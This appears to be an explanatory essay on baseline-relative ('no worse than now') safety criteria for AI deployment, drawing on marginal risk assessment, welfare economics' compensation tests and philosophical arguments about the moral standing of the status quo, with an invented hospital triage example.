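# Is "no worse than the status quo" a sound safety criterion for AI?

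## What "no worse than now" leaves to be decided

People deciding whether to deploy a new artificial intelligence (AI) system often compare it with something that already exists and accept it if it does no worse. A regulator may want a driverless car to crash no more often than a human driver. A software company may want its new model to give would-be attackers no more help than older models gave. These rules are baseline-relative criteria, under which a system is acceptable if it does no worse than a baseline, whatever the absolute level of harm. The baseline is the state, system or course of events that the evaluator compares the new system with.

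The idea is older than AI. European transport regulation has the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good", under which a new system may pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Other industries use fixed limits instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An aircraft design that exceeded the American limit would not meet the standard even if every aircraft now flying were worse.

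Fixed limits apply to absolute risk, the total risk that a system or an industry poses. Baseline-relative criteria apply to marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a system and the risk under a stated baseline. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a method for assessing AI systems that replace existing processes, defines marginal risk as the risk of the new system minus the risk of the baseline, so a positive result means added risk and a negative one means reduced risk. The result does not show how high either risk is. For example, a fall from 80 deaths to 79 and a fall from one death to none both come out as minus one.

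### Why evaluators compare

The main reason is that absolute risk is often very hard to estimate. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and that there is little evidence about them. A comparison can still mean something when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Everyday decisions raise a similar problem, because evaluators often have no correct answers to score a system against. Chen and colleagues list four reasons for this. The answer may be unknowable, for example because no one can observe what a defendant held in jail would have done on bail. It may arrive years late, as when a government supplier turns out to be fraudulent long after winning the contract. Establishing it may take too much expert time. Or an organisation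 may prefer not to collect it, for instance because its staff do not want anyone to track their accuracy.

There is usually no flawless option. The human or automated process that an AI system would replace has its own errors and biases, and requiring perfection only of the AI system would leave those errors in place. Refusing the system then harms people too. If it would prevent deaths that the current process causes, more people die each year it is delayed.

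This argument supports comparing a new system with the status quo, but it gives little reason to treat the status quo as an acceptable standard. Chen and colleagues observe that organisations rarely measure the risks of their existing processes, and generally accept them because nothing has gone badly wrong or because no better alternative exists. Whether the status quo deserves any weight beyond that is a separate moral question. To apply "no worse", an evaluator must also choose the baseline, the measure of harm, the unit compared (the whole population, each group or each person) and the tolerance margin, which is how much worse the new system may be and still pass.

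### The baseline and the measure of harm

For the most advanced AI models, Williams and colleagues distinguish four baselines: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model counts as "no worse than now". A model that would help an attacker about as much as several rival models already do adds little risk to the world as it stands, but its marginal risk may be large compared with a world without modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examined developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which of these two comparisons they use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, still uses the comparison with what is already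 available. It treats the added risk of a release as minimal if the model merely repeats capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere.

A date in the past is also a different baseline from what would have happened anyway. The past is fixed, and an evaluator can look up its accident figures, but what would have happened anyway is a forecast that changes as other people act. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly distinguishes standards fixed at a point in time from assessments of marginal risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the difficult question of whether a company should count the models it expects its competitors to release. If every company did, each could behave recklessly in part because it expected the others to.

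Some harms, such as those from people losing control of an AI system, have no history without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk without large language models as its baseline and estimates it from historical frequencies and incident reports. That works for cyberattacks, which people carried out long before such models existed, but it does not carry over directly to loss of control. If the baseline risk is zero, marginal and absolute risk are equal, and the evaluator still has to decide how much absolute risk is acceptable, which the comparison was meant to avoid.

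The measure of harm matters as much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating an increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Evaluators must also choose between a rate and a total. A new chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice as often per user as an existing one is no worse by rate, but if it brings in new users, more people receive dangerous advice. Williams and colleagues expect accidental harms of this sort to grow with the number of people exposed.

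Evaluators often can't measure the harm itself, so they measure a substitute. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly set their limits by what a model can do rather than by the likelihood and severity of harm. Chen and colleagues measure, among other things, how consistent a system's outputs are. Consistency is easy to compute, but consistent outputs can still be biased, just as two reviewers who share a prejudice can agree with each other.

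The criterion is also harder to apply when risk has several measures. Chen and colleagues treat risk as a list that includes safety, fairness, privacy and cost, and they count one system as better only if it is no worse on any selected measure and strictly better on at least one. When the measures conflict, they call the systems incomparable. That is honest, but anyone who has to choose between the systems must still decide how to weigh privacy against safety.

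### Totals, groups and single persons

Economists have long argued about how to judge a change that helps some people and hurts others. The most demanding standard is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few real policies meet it. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a weaker standard. A Kaldor–Hicks improvement is a change whose gainers could compensate its losers and still gain, whether or not they do. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, recounts Kaldor's example, the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought it was enough that the rest of the community would still have been better off after compensating the landowners in full. Whether the landowners should receive the money was, he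 wrote, "a political question". The test has logical faults, but it explains why everyone except the losers can see a favourable total as an improvement.

An evaluator can also apply the criterion to groups, rather than to the total or to each person. The evaluator can require that no group be made worse off, or can consider only the group that fares worst. The second option resembles the maximin criterion, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls did much to make economists take that criterion seriously alongside the utilitarian sum of everyone's welfare.

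Timing complicates any comparison of persons. Judging ex ante means comparing each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while judging ex post means comparing what then happens to each person. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) show in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that the two can conflict. Some choices offer every person a somewhat higher expected value but leave those who end up worst off substantially less well off than the alternative would have. Their real-world example is a decision about mammograms that an American public-health panel faced in 2009. They argue that better prospects for everyone are not enough to justify such a choice.

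### How much worse still counts as "no worse"

No test on a sample of cases can show that two error rates are exactly equal, so evaluators allow a tolerance margin. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the condition as Δ ≤ δ, where Δ is the difference between the new system and the old and δ is the margin. The evaluator must establish this with a stated statistical confidence. The paper applies the condition, with a margin of 5%, to a pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score each bid for a government contract. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for pairs of human reviewers and 2.8% for pairs of one human and the AI.

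That margin is larger than the baseline rate. If it limits the difference between the two rates, a new process with 8% inconsistency would have met it. At one point Lee and colleagues enter 2.8% as Δ, which suggests that the margin limits the new rate itself. In that case, any rate up to 5% would have met it, and the human reviewers' rate would play no part in the test. Lee and colleagues also compare the two rates directly, and the AI pair's is lower, but only by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than half a bid out of 200.

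### An invented hospital

In this invented example, a hospital uses a triage system to rank 1,000 arriving patients a year by urgency, with 800 in group A and 200 in group B. The hospital can keep the present system or replace it with X, Y or Z. The table gives the share of each group that suffers a serious error, with the number of patients in brackets.

| System | Group A | Group B | All patients |
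|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5% (40) | 20% (40) | 80 |
| X | 3% (24) | 25% (50) | 74 |
| Y | 5.5% (44) | 8% (16) | 60 |
| Z | 5% (40) | 20% (40) | 80, all different people |

The verdicts below hold if every error does the same damage, each patient's risk is the rate for the group, and nobody can tell in advance whom Z will harm.

| Version of the rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total errors may not rise | pass | pass | pass |
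| The change must be a Kaldor–Hicks improvement | pass | pass | fail |
| No group's error rate may rise | fail | fail | pass |
| No group's rate may rise by more than 1 percentage point | fail | pass | pass |
| The worst-off group's rate may not rise | fail | pass | pass |
| No patient's prospects may worsen (ex ante) | fail | fail | pass |
| No patient may fare worse than under today's system (ex post) | fail | fail | fail |

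System X prevents 16 errors in group A and causes ten more in group B, whose patients were already four times as likely to suffer an error. The total falls by six, but this count treats all errors as equally harmful. If patients in group B are frailer, and an error harms them more than 1.6 times as much as it harms patients in group A, the ten extra errors outweigh the 16 prevented, and X is worse than the status quo overall as well as for group B.

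Y has the opposite problem. It removes 24 of the 40 errors in group B but adds four in group A, so a strict rule that no group may lose blocks it. The hospital keeps its present software, and 20 more patients a year suffer a serious error than would have under Y. A margin of one percentage point would allow Y but not X, and a margin of five points would allow both.

The gap between the groups is 15 percentage points today, 22 under X and 2.5 under Y. The gap alone is not enough to judge a system by, because a system that raised group A's rate to 20% would close it completely and cause 200 errors. The philosopher Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection is aimed at views that equality of that kind is in some way good.

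Z does not reduce the number of errors, yet it passes the group rule that Y fails. It is not a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, because 80 patients gain and 80 lose, with no net gain. Nobody has grounds for complaint ex ante, since each patient faces the same risk as before, but ex post 80 people suffer errors that they would have avoided under today's system. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, favours criteria that behave like ex post ones when the final statistical distribution of well-being is known beforehand, even if nobody knows who will end up where. Here that distribution is the same under Z as today, so a judgement based on it would treat the two as equal, whereas a person-by-person comparison would not. The ex ante verdict also depends on what staff know. If they learned that Z tends to fail patients who arrive at night, those patients' prospects would be worse than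 before, and Z would no longer pass.

All these verdicts take today as the baseline. Suppose the hospital had already arranged to hire more triage nurses, which would have cut errors under the present software to 70. X, with 74, is then better than today but worse than what would have happened without it. If the hospital instead compared itself with a neighbour of the same size that makes 100 serious errors a year, it could install a system that makes 95 and truthfully report that it does no worse.

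## The compensation test: totals that hide who loses

A rule that total errors may not rise would let the hospital install system X, even though group B would suffer more errors than it does today. Economists faced a similar problem in the 1930s, when they wanted a way to recommend reforms that hurt some people without having to say how much one person's loss mattered against another's gain. They asked whether the winners could compensate the losers, but didn't require them to do so.

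### Why economists wanted the test

Arthur Pigou and other Cambridge economists had freely compared different people's welfare. They assumed that everyone has about the same capacity for satisfaction, so a pound means more to a poor person than to a rich one, which supports progressive taxation. Lionel Robbins attacked this assumption in 1932. HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts that he held that equal capacity for satisfaction was not a scientific fact, and that choosing what is best for society was a value judgement outside economics. Roy Harrod replied in 1938 that economists who applied this view strictly could recommend nothing, not even the repeal of the Corn Laws, because almost every policy hurts somebody.

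Kaldor proposed his compensation test in 1939 to answer Harrod's challenge. Hicks (1939) adopted it in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* and explained why he rejected the alternatives. He compared judging a whole economy to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator could substitute his own thermometer, but it would record only his own opinion of what is good for society. He could also average the readings, but that requires weights, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set over another. Equal weights, he wrote, were "just one possible system of weights like the rest". Hicks preferred to ask whether a reform would still show a net advantage if the losers were fully compensated.

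Economists now distinguish two versions of the test. In Kaldor's, a change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers in the new state. In the version named after Hicks, it passes if the losers could not have bribed the gainers, in the old state, to give up the change.

A cap on total harm has the same structure as the compensation test. Gains to some people offset losses to others, and nobody has to compensate the losers. But the test was invented to avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's, and the cap still makes that comparison. It counts every serious error as one, which is the equal weighting that Hicks thought arbitrary. The patients whom system X spares could compensate those it harms only with money. If an error is fatal and the hospital knows in advance who will die, that person might not accept any sum. A count of deaths could then approve a change that a real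 compensation test would block.

Hicks wanted a stricter test than the one named after him. He complained that uncompensated reforms had left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He wanted economists to judge each reform together with a plan for compensation, and to subtract any output lost through paying it. He expected many reforms with small gains to fail this test. He did not think compensation was always due, since that was a question of distribution with no generally acceptable answer.

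The test can even approve a change that hurts everybody. As Lozada states Kaldor's version, society should adopt a policy if some further change could then leave everyone at least as well off as at the start, and someone better off. Suppose one person eats only rice and another only beans, and each has a sack of the right food. A new farming scheme doubles both crops but delivers all the beans to the rice-eater and all the rice to the bean-eater, so both go hungry. If they swapped, each would have two sacks of the right food, so the scheme passes the test even if they never swap.

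### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed with a diagram that Kaldor's test is flawed, because two states of the world can each pass it against the other. The best-known numerical example comes from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) retell it with wheat and cotton in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Person 1 would rather have one unit of each good than two of wheat, and person 2 would rather have one of each than two of cotton.

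| Plan | Person 1 holds | Person 2 holds | Holdings after a possible transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat plan | 2 wheat | 1 cotton | Person 1: 1 wheat. Person 2: 1 wheat and 1 cotton |
| Cotton plan | 1 wheat | 2 cotton | Person 1: 1 wheat and 1 cotton. Person 2: 1 cotton |

Suppose society starts with the wheat plan and considers switching to the cotton plan, which would make person 2 better off and person 1 worse off. The cotton plan passes the compensation test because person 2 could give person 1 a unit of cotton. Person 1 would then have one unit of each good, which is better for them than two of wheat, and person 2 would have one unit of cotton, the same as under the wheat plan.

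Now suppose society starts with the cotton plan. Under the wheat plan, person 1 could give person 2 a unit of wheat. Person 2 would then have one unit of each good, which is better than two of cotton, and person 1 would have one of wheat, as before, so the wheat plan also passes the test. A government that applied the test could switch back and forth forever and record an improvement each time, even though the switches would hurt each person in turn.

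Scitovsky proposed a double test to resolve the contradiction. A new state is better only if redistribution there could make everybody better off than in the old state, and redistribution in the old state could not make everybody better off than in the new one. Neither plan passes this test against the other, so it avoids the contradiction but gives no guidance on which plan to choose.

The double test has a further fault when there are more than two states. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, proved that it is not transitive, so a series of approved changes can end in a state that would fail the test against the first. In the invented example below, the first number in each pair ranks the outcome for person 1 and the second ranks it for person 2. Higher is better, and only the order of the numbers matters.

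| State | Outcome as it stands | Outcome that redistribution could reach |
|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 5) | (6, 2) |
| Q | (3, 3) | (2, 6) |
| R | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |

Q passes the test against P because redistribution under Q could reach (2, 6), which is better for both people than (1, 5), and neither outcome available under P is better for both than (3, 3). By the same reasoning, R passes against Q, and P passes against R. A company that compared each version of a product only with the one before could therefore approve a change from P to Q, then one from Q to R, and then one from R back to P.

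In 1950, Paul Samuelson proposed counting a change as an improvement only if the new state offers better possibilities at every distribution of welfare. This removes the loops but, as the HET Website notes, leaves many ordinary choices unranked. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow treated the reversal as one instance of a general problem. He argued that any method of deriving social choices from individual preferences that meets certain natural conditions will, like majority voting, produce inconsistent choices for some sets of preferences.

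Just and colleagues think the possibility of a reversal should worry people with real decisions to make very little. They show that with fixed technology, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people want less of as they grow richer. With changing technology, it requires production possibilities that cross, so that each state can produce some combination of goods that the other cannot. Better technology usually expands what society can produce without taking anything away. In the farming example, if an acre can grow either crop, person 1 could plant one acre of each instead of accepting either plan as it stands. A reversal also cannot occur if the gainers actually compensate the losers.

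This is a good answer for public works, but a weaker one when one decision system replaces another. New triage software might catch more strokes than the old program but miss more cases of sepsis. If the hospital can run both programs, it can combine their strengths, and the problem largely goes away. If the supplier withdraws the old program, the hospital has to choose between better detection of strokes and better detection of sepsis. The point about payment also doesn't support a rule whose users never intend to compensate the people who lose.

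### Money gains that appear from nowhere

Practical cost-benefit analysis usually adds up gains and losses in money. The usual measure is the compensating variation, the most that a person could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. For a loser it is negative, and its size is the payment that would make up for the loss. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the sum over all people can be positive even when the gainers could not compensate the losers, although a positive sum seems to imply that they could.

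Suppose two people share 100 units of food and 100 of fuel. Person 1 always spends three-quarters of her income on food, and person 2 spends a quarter of his. With incomes of $100 each, both goods sell for $1. A government then transfers goods from person 2 to person 1 until their incomes, at the new market prices, are $250 and $50. Fuel still costs $1, but food now costs $2 because person 1, who prefers food, has most of the money. The total amounts of food and fuel haven't changed. With standard (Cobb–Douglas) preferences that match these spending shares, the compensating variations are as follows.

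| Change | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From equal to unequal incomes | +$81.80 | −$68.90 | +$12.90 |
| From unequal back to equal incomes | −$48.70 | +$58.00 | +$9.30 |

The calculation gives a net gain in each direction, although the change only moves a fixed stock of goods between two people. The gain comes from the change in prices. At the new prices, each person could return to their old level of welfare for less than the cost of their old goods, by using less of whatever had become relatively more expensive. The sum includes that saving as a benefit, but the market could not supply both people with the goods they would need to make it. Person 1 therefore could not compensate person 2 and keep $12.90.

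An entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law* reports that the sum of compensating variations is never negative for a move between two efficient allocations, and is generally positive when relative prices change. Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, conclude that a positive sum does not establish that compensation is possible, even where governments can transfer money without cost. Johansson and Kriström (2022), in *The Boadway Paradox Revisited*, address this by calculating the variations for an economy in which the compensation takes place. The sum for a pure redistribution is then zero, as it should be.

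The ordinary sum is therefore more reliable for small changes than for large ones. New software in one hospital will hardly change any prices, so the sum may be close enough. Automation that lowers wages across whole occupations changes prices a great deal, so a positive total is much weaker evidence that the winners could compensate the losers.

### Paying to get something, or being paid to give it up

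The verdict can also depend on which arrangement is already in place. Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots along a quiet street and would earn $3,000 a year from them. The residents would give up the quiet for no less than $5,000. If the street is quiet today, the company can't afford to compensate them, and the robots fail the test. Now suppose the robots are already there. The residents would have to buy the quiet, and because they are not rich, they could pay at most $1,000. That is less than the company would lose, so removing the robots also fails the test. The existing arrangement stays in both cases, although the street, the robots and the people's tastes are the same.

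Economists call the $1,000 the residents' willingness to pay and the $5,000 their willingness to accept. Just and colleagues note that for normal goods, which people want more of as they grow richer, willingness to accept is at least as large as willingness to pay. This makes reversals, in which both changes pass, unusual in their analysis, but it also allows both changes to fail. An evaluator who chooses the baseline then decides, in effect, whether the residents already have a right to quiet or would have to buy it.

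Choi, in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, disputes the charge that efficiency needs an arbitrary baseline. He argues that we can determine which states of the world are Pareto or Kaldor–Hicks efficient without one. Even if he is right, the street can still have a baseline problem, because more than one state may be efficient and a rule of "no worse than now" is meant for deciding whether to leave the present state, not for listing the efficient ones.

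### Do the losses even out?

Even if the compensation test were consistent, the moral objection would remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as a dilemma. If the gainers compensate the losers, everyone gains and the Pareto criterion is enough. If they don't, the losers are still worse off, and it is little comfort to them that they could have been compensated. Economists have offered several defences of leaving the losers uncompensated.

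Hicks argued in 1941 that a society which consistently adopts efficient changes will make nearly everyone better off in the long run, since people who lose from one change will gain from others. Zerbe and Scott defend a modern version of this argument. They judge a whole portfolio of projects together, and argue that using cost-benefit analysis consistently is likely to benefit everyone. Ian Little replied to Hicks in 1950 that nothing guarantees the later gains.

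The defence depends on losses being spread across people over time. Suppose each of 100 decisions gives three units of benefit to 60% of people and takes two from the other 40%. If chance picks the losers afresh each time, a person can expect to end up 100 units ahead, and almost nobody will be behind. If the same 40% lose every time, each of them ends up 200 units behind. The average is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who tracks only the total will not notice the difference.

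In the hospital, system X adds errors in the group that already has the higher error rate. If the next system is trained on the same records, it may well fail the same patients. The defence also works only if people survive their losses, so it suits tariffs better than fatal accidents.

### Can taxes do the redistributing?

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave the best-known argument for leaving distribution to the tax system, in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax in Redistributing Income* (1994). If courts made rich defendants pay more than the harm they caused, in order to help the poor, people would have slightly less reason to become rich, just as under a higher income tax. But the rule would also lead rich people to take excessive care or give up useful activities. A tax that moved the same amount of money would have only the first effect. They conclude that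 lawmakers should choose efficient legal rules and use taxes to address inequality.

The logic holds only if the tax actually changes. If a legislature approves the efficient rule and never adjusts the tax, the poor get the rule without the offsetting transfer. An income tax also depends on income, and a patient who suffers a triage error may earn as much as one whom the new system has saved. The argument therefore addresses inequality between rich and poor, but not losses within an income group. Helping those losers would take a compensation fund and a way to identify them, or at least their group.

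### Weighting the losses

Another fix keeps the total but gives more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. An unweighted total tends to favour the rich because they can pay more for what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weighted sums of willingness to pay, and full social welfare functions, as ways to avoid the faults of the compensation tests.

The US government's 2023 revision of Circular A-4, its guide to regulatory analysis, allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income and suggested an elasticity of 1.4. With that elasticity, a dollar counts about 2.6 times as much for someone with half the median income, and about 0.38 times as much for someone with twice the median. Suppose that for each person at twice the median who gains $300 from a policy, one person at half the median loses $100. The unweighted total is a gain of $200 per pair,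 but the weighted total is a loss of about $150. President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn in January 2025.

Using weights requires the comparison between people that Robbins wanted to exclude, but an unweighted sum requires one too, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Little held that such comparisons are ordinary empirical judgements, and Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them on grounds of common sense and practice. A more serious limit is that weighting changes which policies pass the test but does not compensate anyone who loses. The weights also have to reflect the relevant disadvantage. Income weights would not help group B if its patients were frailer than group A's but no poorer.

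### Consent in place of payment

Lawyers and philosophers argued over the same question in 1980. Richard Posner, then a law professor at Chicago, defended wealth maximisation, the view that judges should choose the rules that create the most value, measured by what people will pay. He answered the complaint about uncompensated losers by arguing that they had, in effect, consented. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no grievance, he argued, because the price already reflected the risk. Similarly, if a cheaper liability rule lowers every driver's insurance premiums, all drivers would choose it in advance, including those who later receive no damages after a crash.

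Ronald Dworkin objected that a person who would have consented has not actually consented. In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), he also asked why wealth should count at all. In his example, Derek would sell a book for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it, but a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya for nothing. Social wealth rises by a dollar, yet Dworkin saw no way in which society was better off. In a second version, Derek is poor and sick and the book is one of his few comforts, while Amartya is rich and unlikely to read it. The transfer is then plainly bad, even though it increases wealth by the same amount.

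Coleman used the reversal example in the Hofstra Law Review's *Symposium on Efficiency as a Legal Concern* (1980) to argue that the test could not guide decisions. Ng writes in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization* that Posner later retreated into pragmatism in response to criticism.

The appeal to consent is most convincing when people share a risk and cannot tell who will lose. Posner's drivers and the patients under system Z are close to that position. The appeal does not cover system X, because patients in group B have reason to refuse that system before anyone falls ill. Dworkin's objection also stands in both cases unless someone has actually asked the people affected for their consent.

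### AI and displaced workers

Unpaid compensation could matter most in automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz identify two main ways in which AI increases inequality. Innovators collect a surplus from their inventions, and the technology changes the prices of labour, capital and land, which lowers some people's wages and gives a windfall to owners whose returns rise. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that, under plausible conditions, a government can tax such windfalls without discouraging production and use the money to compensate workers who would otherwise lose. AI could then be a Pareto improvement.

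The market does not make the winners compensate the losers. If governments do not redistribute, or can do so only at high cost, workers can end up worse off even though total output has grown. It is then rational for them to oppose the technology.

Insurance could in principle compensate some of the people who lose. Mukoyama's *In Defense of the Kaldor-Hicks Criterion* (2023) shows that if people can trade securities that pay out when a policy changes, a change that meets the Kaldor–Hicks criterion can raise everyone's consumption without later government redistribution. The result applies when people trade while the change still looks very unlikely. A translator or call-centre worker would therefore have had to buy protection against AI years before it seemed a threat, in a market that barely exists.

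The American record on compensating people who lose from trade is not encouraging. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that government payments rose in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, but replaced only a small part of the income that households there had lost. The United States had a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, Trade Adjustment Assistance, but its authority to accept newly displaced workers lapsed in July 2022.

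## Does the present state of affairs deserve special standing?

Since governments rarely compensate the losers, it can seem attractive to adopt a stricter rule that allows a change only if it leaves nobody worse off. Such a rule protects people in a weak position, but it also protects advantages that nobody should have had, because everyone who gains from the present arrangement can veto a change. In the invented hospital, a rule of this kind blocked system Y, which would have helped group B far more than it hurt group A. The Kaldor–Hicks test removes the veto by letting other people's gains outweigh the loss, but several economists and philosophers have defended giving the present some special weight.

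### Reform by consent

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made the classic case for unanimity in 1896, in a study of just taxation. He wanted parliament to vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes that would pay for it. He reasoned that if a project was worth more than it cost, some way of sharing the cost would leave every taxpayer better off, so nearly everyone should be able to support it. If no such division existed, the project was not worth its cost, and a majority that passed it anyway would make other people pay for its own benefits. Because one stubborn member could block a good project, Wicksell settled for a very large majority in practice.

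He also made an exception, which his followers often leave out, for wealth that rests on privileges of doubtful legitimacy. He argued that taxes can be fair only if property is fairly distributed, so society may revise the distribution of such wealth. He thought it unrealistic to wait for the owners to agree.

The American economist James Buchanan built on Wicksell's rule and was stricter about the starting point. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) he argued that reform has to begin from where people are now, because nobody has the authority to impose a better distribution. He did not claim that the present one was good. In his view, an economist who recommends a reform is only guessing that it would be an improvement, and the agreement of the people affected tests that guess. He expected that even privileged people would sometimes agree to give something up, if they feared that the existing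 order would otherwise collapse and leave them with less.

People who have nothing to fear have no such reason to agree. Unanimity is also hard to reach, because each person can hold out for a larger share of the gains. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock accepted this in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), but argued that people could agree unanimously, in advance, to make everyday decisions by a less demanding rule. A hospital's patients might similarly accept a procedure for choosing software without voting on each program. Agreeing in advance works best before people know which group they are in. Patients who already know that the software fails people like them would want to see the procedure's likely results first.

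### Keeping what has value

In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's family, and Job later has ten more children. However good the second family is, Job still has reason to wish he had kept the first. Cohen thought that valuing a thing resembles loving a person in this respect, and that someone who would swap a great painting for a slightly better one cares about the amount of value rather than the painting.

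This reason can be outweighed, and it applies only to things worth keeping. As Nebel notes, the status quo sometimes preserves injustice or harm, and then the principle doesn't support keeping it. The principle could be a reason to keep a ward where the nurses know their patients, but not to keep a 20% rate of serious errors.

Another reason for caution is that people know many of the faults of an arrangement they have lived with but can only guess at the faults of its replacement. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that an innate preference for the familiar probably still has some adaptive value. However, Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, argue that surprises can also be good. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected loss from bad surprises exceeds the expected gain from good ones. By that standard, caution makes most sense when a mistake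 would be large and permanent. A hospital that can switch its old software back on within an hour risks less by trying a replacement than one that has dismissed the staff who ran the old system.

### How the present came about

A state is Pareto-optimal if nobody can become better off without somebody becoming worse off. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a society can meet this condition and still be "perfectly disgusting". If stopping the emperor Nero from burning Rome would have made Nero less happy, then letting him burn it was Pareto-optimal. Sen later warned about relying on how satisfied people are. Nebel cites Sen's examples of the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, who come to want little because they expect little. A test based on consent or complaints would count their resignation as support for the status quo.

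In *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the idea that existing entitlements are a neutral starting point. The title refers to a 1905 case about New York's ban on bakery employees working more than 10 hours a day or 60 a week. The US Supreme Court struck the limit down by five votes to four because it violated liberty of contract (Reason, *Lochner and Liberty*). According to Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein argued that the justices judged new laws against a baseline of market ordering under the common law, which they treated as part of nature even though it was itself a legal construct.

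Two later cases on minimum wages show how much depends on the choice of baseline. In 1923 the Court described a minimum wage as forcing employers to support poor workers, which assumes that the baseline is the market wage. In 1937 it upheld a minimum wage, this time with a living wage as the implicit baseline. It said that without the law the community was in effect subsidising "unconscionable employers", since the public had to support workers whose pay did not cover their living costs.

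Bernstein disputes Sunstein's account of what the justices believed. Sunstein conceded in *Reply Lochnering* (2003) that his article was not legal history, but maintained that the Court's narrow view of what states could regulate was closely connected to its common-law baselines. Whoever is right about the justices, if the law created an entitlement, leaving it alone is also a legal choice. An entitlement isn't unjust merely because the law created it, since the law also created the minimum wage.

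Robert Nozick and David Gauthier, whose political philosophies both centre on property and bargaining, had to decide how to treat starting points that rest on force. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick called it a threat because the slave would prefer what morality requires to what usually happens.

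In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier described masters who offer to stop beating their slaves if the slaves serve them voluntarily. Both sides would gain, since the masters could dismiss their overseers and the slaves would no longer be beaten. Once the beatings stop, however, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier concluded that fair bargaining cannot start from gains that one side made by worsening the other's position, and he criticised Buchanan for accepting a starting point shaped by force.

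Even without force, the baseline is open to dispute. Gauthier compared a person's position with what it would have been in the other party's absence. By that standard, a rich man who ignores a starving neighbour has not worsened the neighbour's position, so the neighbour has to bargain while hungry. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick allowed people to claim unowned land if others ended up no worse off than when everyone could use it. Cohen objected that this baseline was too low because it ignored how much better the others might have done if everyone had owned the land jointly. A "no worse" test is easy to pass when the evaluator compares the proposal only with a poor alternative.

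### Abolition with compensation for the owners

When Britain abolished colonial slavery, it compensated slave owners for losing an unjust advantage. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 provided them with £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, or about £25 for each of the roughly 800,000 enslaved people it applied to. The enslaved people received none of this money. Most also had to work without pay for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838, so their unpaid labour formed part of the owners' compensation. The government borrowed most of the £20 million, and the Treasury paid off the last of the resulting debt in 2015.

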